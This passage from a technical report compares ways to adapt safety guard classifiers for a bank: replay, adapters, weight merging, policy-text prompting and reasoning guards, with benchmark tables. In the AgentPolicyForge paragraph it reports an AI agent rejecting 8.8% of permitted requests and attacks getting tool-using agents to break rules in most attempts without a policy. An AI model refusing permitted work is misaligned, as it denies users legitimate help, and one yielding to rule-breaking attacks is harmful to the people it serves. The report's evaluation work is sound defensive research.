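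Another option is to ignore the base guard's fraud flags and use it only for harms missing from the local data. This could avoid most of the false alarms about PINs and stolen cards, but it depends on the base guard's ability to identify the type of harm correctly. In Mo and colleagues' tests, base guards were much worse at identifying the type of harm than at detecting harm, partly because the test used its own list of categories.

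Running two guards roughly doubles the computation. At the hosted price given earlier, checking the bank's 100,000 messages would cost about 48 dollars instead of 24. If the customized guard is a LoRA adapter, the two guards can share the original weights, so running both takes little extra memory. The extra false alarms will probably cost the bank more than the extra computation.

### Methods, requirements and evidence

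| Method | What the operator needs | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Varied examples of the harms missing locally | Sangfor's guard kept its general performance over six updates (Ming and colleagues) |
| Matching the base model's outputs | The base guard's scores on varied messages | Chat models stayed close to their original behaviour (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado) |
| LoRA adapter | A low learning rate and few training steps | Better than full fine-tuning in one small guard (Yang and colleagues), but did not prevent damage in others (Hossain and colleagues) |
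| Weight averaging | Both sets of weights, and tests of missing harms to choose λ | Restored safety in chat models (*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*) |
| Reinforcement learning | Labelled messages and more computation | Less forgetting in a general language model (Shenfeld and colleagues) |
| Penalty on internal change | Probes for every harm, and access to internal states | Partial recovery in three guards, on 20 prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) |
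| Several versions of each case | Varied safety cases rewritten in different formats | Almost no average loss in a 0.6B guard (Pham and colleagues) |
| Specialist for each domain | A router, and some old data to update it | Kept more ability to name harms than one guard trained in sequence (Mo and colleagues) |
| Both guards | About twice the computation, and tolerance for more false alarms | Recall cannot fall below the base guard's if its threshold stays the same |

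## Would changing the policy text instead of the weights avoid the loss?

Changing only the policy text rules out forgetting, because the guard's weights stay the same, but the guard can still apply the new text incorrectly or not at all. The method works best when the operator's rules differ from the developer's and the guard already interprets the messages correctly. It helps less with unfamiliar language or formats, or with rules that are hard to write down. Much of the evidence comes from the guards' own developers, who often tested them on policies and messages written by language models.

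### How a guard learns to read a policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier has to infer the policy from labelled examples. A policy-following guard receives the policy text with every message, so the bank can ban personalised investment advice by adding a sentence to that text.

Training has to make the correct label depend on the policy text. If every training example came with the same policy, a guard could ignore the policy and still get every label right. *Shieldstral* describes one solution. A language model rewrites a safe text so that it breaks one rule but not a similar one. The training data then includes the rewritten text twice, for example with the answer "yes" to a question about violence and "no" to a question about kidnapping.

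Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, trained an image guard on pairs in which one policy blocks an image and another allows the same image. They added a loss that compares the guard's "unsafe" scores under the two policies:

pair loss = max(0, m − (s_block − s_allow))

Here m is the smallest acceptable gap between the scores. If m is 1, scores of 2.0 and 1.6 give a loss of 0.6, while scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give no loss. Recognising that an image looks risky doesn't reduce this loss, because it raises both scores equally.

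Some guards also write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. OpenAI trained the internal predecessor of gpt-oss-safeguard to do this with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts.

### How editing the text can still lose recall

If a new policy causes problems, the bank can restore the old text and get the old behaviour back. But a badly edited policy can lower recall while it is in use. Suppose the bank replaces the developer's list of harms with its own rules on fraud and investment advice. A guard that follows this policy correctly will pass a message about self-harm, because no rule forbids it.

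In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) deleted every rule from the policy as an extreme test. The F1 scores of three models, which had ranged from 27% to 57%, fell below 6% because the models labelled nearly everything safe. The bank should therefore add its rules to the standard list and keep the rules on harms that its customers have never mentioned.

Models still make errors when given a complete policy. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested AI agents that use software tools. When Claude Sonnet 5 had no policy, 98.5% of attempts to make it break the rules succeeded. With the policy in its instructions, 14.8% succeeded, and the model rejected 8.8% of permitted requests. Separate models that read the policy and checked the agent's actions let through 10% to 17% of violations.

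### Whether the verdict follows the policy

Song and colleagues built a test from 265 images and 28 policies. Almost every image is acceptable under some policies and not under others. Their Policy Shift Score is based on pairs of test cases that share an image but have opposite correct labels, and a pair counts only if the guard gets both right. A guard that guessed at random would score about 25%, and one that gave each image the same verdict under every policy would score zero.

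| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model | 20.6% | 4.8% | 0.27 s |
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6% | 1.6% | 0.28 s |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2% | 3.2% | 2.08 s |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B | 51.0% | 4.0% | 0.15 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6% | 50.6% | 5.96 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9% | 72.1% | 0.16 s |

GuardReasoner's F1 looks moderate, but its Policy Shift Score shows that it rarely changed its verdict correctly when the policy changed. SafeGuard-VL-RL also rarely did, although Piao and colleagues had designed it to adapt to new policies.

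PolicyShiftGuard was trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so training made a large difference. Its F1 was still much lower on policies absent from its training (67.0%) than on familiar ones (86.8%). The second stage of training improved F1 only when it included the pair loss. The full second stage raised F1 from 72.9% to 76.9%, while the version without the pair loss lowered it to 59.2%.

Li and colleagues tested text guards by removing only the rule that a message broke, which made "safe" the correct label. Qwen3-4B, a general model, changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to follow policies, changed its verdict in only 36%. Reordering the rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

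Li and colleagues conclude that training on policies weakened DynaGuard's ability to reason about them. The comparison does not show this, because the two models differ in size. Qwen3-4B also missed most violations even with the full policy, which may have made it look more responsive to the rule's removal. The test is still useful, and the bank could run it by scoring requests for investment advice with and without its new rule.

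Shieldstral's developers tested versions of their guard on unfamiliar policies. The false positive rates below are estimates from the reported accuracy and recall.

| Training | Recall | Precision | F1 | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety data | 46.0% | 90.8% | 61.1% | About 10% |
| Public data and generated pairs | 95.0% | 75.9% | 84.4% | About 50% |
| Weights merged from both versions and a general model | 85.7% | 92.0% | 88.7% | About 13% |

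About 62% of the test items are violations, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 77%. The generated pairs greatly increased recall, partly because they made the guard flag more of everything. Many of the false alarms were probably harmful texts that broke a different rule, so ordinary customers would trigger fewer.

On a separate test, the final Shieldstral had an F1 of 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for a version of gpt-oss-safeguard nearly seven times its size.

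### Whether reasoning helps

In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same safety dataset with and without written reasoning. They then tested both versions on two sets of custom policies, DynaGuardrail and CoSA. DynaGuardrail includes bans on financial and tax advice. CoSA has settings where ordinary safety rules may not apply, such as a game that permits slurs.

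| Version | F1, DynaGuardrail | F1, CoSA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.746 | 0.822 | 0.788 |
| Trained to give only a verdict | 0.871 | 0.818 | 0.845 |
| Trained to reason first | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.878 |
| Trained to reason in one sentence | 0.876 | 0.837 | 0.854 |

Sreedhar and colleagues report that reasoning gives an advantage of 3–4%. Nearly all of it comes from CoSA, because the difference on DynaGuardrail is no larger than the variation between runs. Reasoning therefore seems to help most when a policy contradicts what the guard learned in training.

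Reasoning can also make results worse. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) reports that reasoning raised F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 in CoSA's game setting but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 in the film setting. For the ban on financial advice, F1 was 0.84 without reasoning and 0.85 with it, and Granite Guardian 3.3 scored 0.83. This is the closest published test of the bank's rule on investment advice, and it suggests that existing guards can apply such a rule fairly well from text alone.

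Another guard comes from the bank Capital One. In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to judge messages against several policies and to decide for each policy whether to reason. They used supervised training, then reinforcement learning, and tested the models after each stage on policy categories held out of training.

| Stage | Gemma 4 E4B, F1 | Gemma, policies reasoned about | Nemotron Nano 4B, F1 | Nemotron, policies reasoned about |
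|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 74.8% | 21.9% | 26.8% | 56.2% |
| After supervised training | 76.5% | 0.4% | 46.3% | 0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 80.1% | 31.8% | 64.5% | 36.3% |

Supervised training improved the verdicts but almost eliminated the reasoning. Reinforcement learning restored the reasoning by giving the highest reward when it corrected a wrong verdict and the heaviest penalty when it made a correct verdict wrong. Late in training, Gemma's reasoning corrected about 23% of the verdicts for which it was used and changed about 17% from right to wrong, so the net benefit was small.

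The reinforcement stage also used different and harder examples, which could explain some of its gains. The test policies came from the same automated process as the training policies, so an operator's real policies may be harder to follow.

### Policy text compared with local training

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested the two models on inputs that each came with several policies. The larger model got every policy right for 46.3% of inputs and the smaller one for 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the general models they were made from. This measure is strict, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time.

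OpenAI also reports, without giving figures, that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still perform better, and suggests training one for more complex risks. Written rules alone were also not enough in the Reddit experiment by Zhan and colleagues. Moderators' decisions may follow habits that the written rules leave out.

An operator can also put past decisions into the prompt as examples. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* compared this with written rules on 1,000 random Bluesky posts. Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.59 with examples and 0.60 with rules, but the sample had only 27 unsafe posts, so this small difference means little. Examples made open-weight models over six times slower.

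| | Changing the policy text | Fine-tuning on local messages |
|---|---|---|
| Local rules | Works for rules that are easy to state | Can learn unwritten rules from thousands of labels |
| Delay | Longer with a long policy or reasoning | Usually the same as for the base guard |
| Cost | More computation for every message | Labelling, training and testing at the start |
| Unfamiliar vocabulary | Helps only with terms the policy can explain | Can learn from examples |
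| Calibration | Can change with every edit | Can change with every round of training |
| Harms missing locally | Guard keeps its ability if their rules stay in the policy | Guard may forget them |

In Sreedhar and colleagues' tests, a verdict took 0.019 seconds without reasoning, 35% longer with a single sentence of reasoning, and 171% longer with full reasoning. Kazemi Rad and colleagues used a different setup, in which gpt-oss-safeguard took 8 seconds per example at its lowest reasoning setting and 63 seconds at its highest. The highest setting also lowered its F1 on unfamiliar policies from 86.7% to 77.7%.

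Long policies cost more even without reasoning. Bluesky's policy is about 3,000 words, or roughly 4,000 tokens. If the bank used one that long, each message might take 4,500 tokens instead of 500. At the hosted price given earlier, checking 100,000 messages would then cost about $218 instead of $24. Software that stores the processed policy between messages can reduce the cost.

OpenAI limits the delay and computation by using small, fast classifiers to choose which content its reasoning model reviews. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. If the bank used its customized guard as the first filter, any self-harm message the guard missed would never reach the second model. The first filter therefore needs high recall on every type of harm.

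Calibration needs checking after each policy edit. On Bluesky, adding detailed rules to the prompt roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged, much as raising the threshold would. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes the guard's scores as calibrated, but F1 at a threshold of 0.5 does not measure calibration. To choose a threshold, the bank would need labelled examples for each new rule.

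### When the text is enough

Changing the policy text suits concept shift, where the guard understands a message but the operator wants a different label, as with the bank's rule on investment advice. Stating in the policy that customers may ask about forgotten PINs could also remove some false alarms, if the guard can tell those questions from attempts to get into someone else's account.

Changing the policy text helps less when the guard doesn't understand the message. For the Taiwanese slang that the base guard missed, a policy could describe the question format and define some of the words, but it could not list every insult or spelling. Baszta's low scores for harmful prompts written as instructions are a similar problem, because familiar harms appeared in an unfamiliar style.

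There is also little evidence on how well classifiers follow a policy in languages other than English. Sreedhar and colleagues used only English data. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but with general knowledge questions, and it warns that the results do not directly measure classification. In *BabelSafe* (2026), Zhao, Chen and colleagues trained a guard on messages based on AI regulations in 13 language settings. The larger version of the guard also accepts an operator's own rules. It had a higher F1 than 11 other guards on their benchmark, but its training messages came from the same benchmark.

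A guard that takes a policy as input may still not follow it. On the random Bluesky posts, Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model Meta made it from. Giving it the full policy text did not close the gap.

### Fine-tuning a policy-following guard

An operator with both new rules and language unfamiliar to the guard can fine-tune a policy-following guard on local messages, but this changes the weights and makes forgetting possible again. Also, if every message in the bank's training data came with the same policy, the guard could learn the bank's labels without using the policy text, and later edits to that text might have no effect. The bank could reduce this risk by removing the violated rules from some examples and changing their labels to "safe", as was done in training Llama Guard.

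The evidence on whether a guard would still follow other policies after such training is only indirect, and the results depend on the training data. In Sreedhar and colleagues' experiment, training Llama 3.1 8B to give only verdicts improved its F1 on DynaGuardrail by 0.125 and barely changed it on CoSA. But training on a policy that allowed everything had caused a total collapse on the five-policy image test by Piao and colleagues. On the same test, QwenGuard scored 32.8%, compared with 48.7% for the general Qwen2.5-VL-7B. PolicyShiftGuard scored 61.7%, probably because its training varied the policy for the same image.

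These comparisons start from general models, not guards that already followed policies. No one appears to have fine-tuned a policy-following guard on one operator's mostly safe traffic and compared its recall under other policies before and after.
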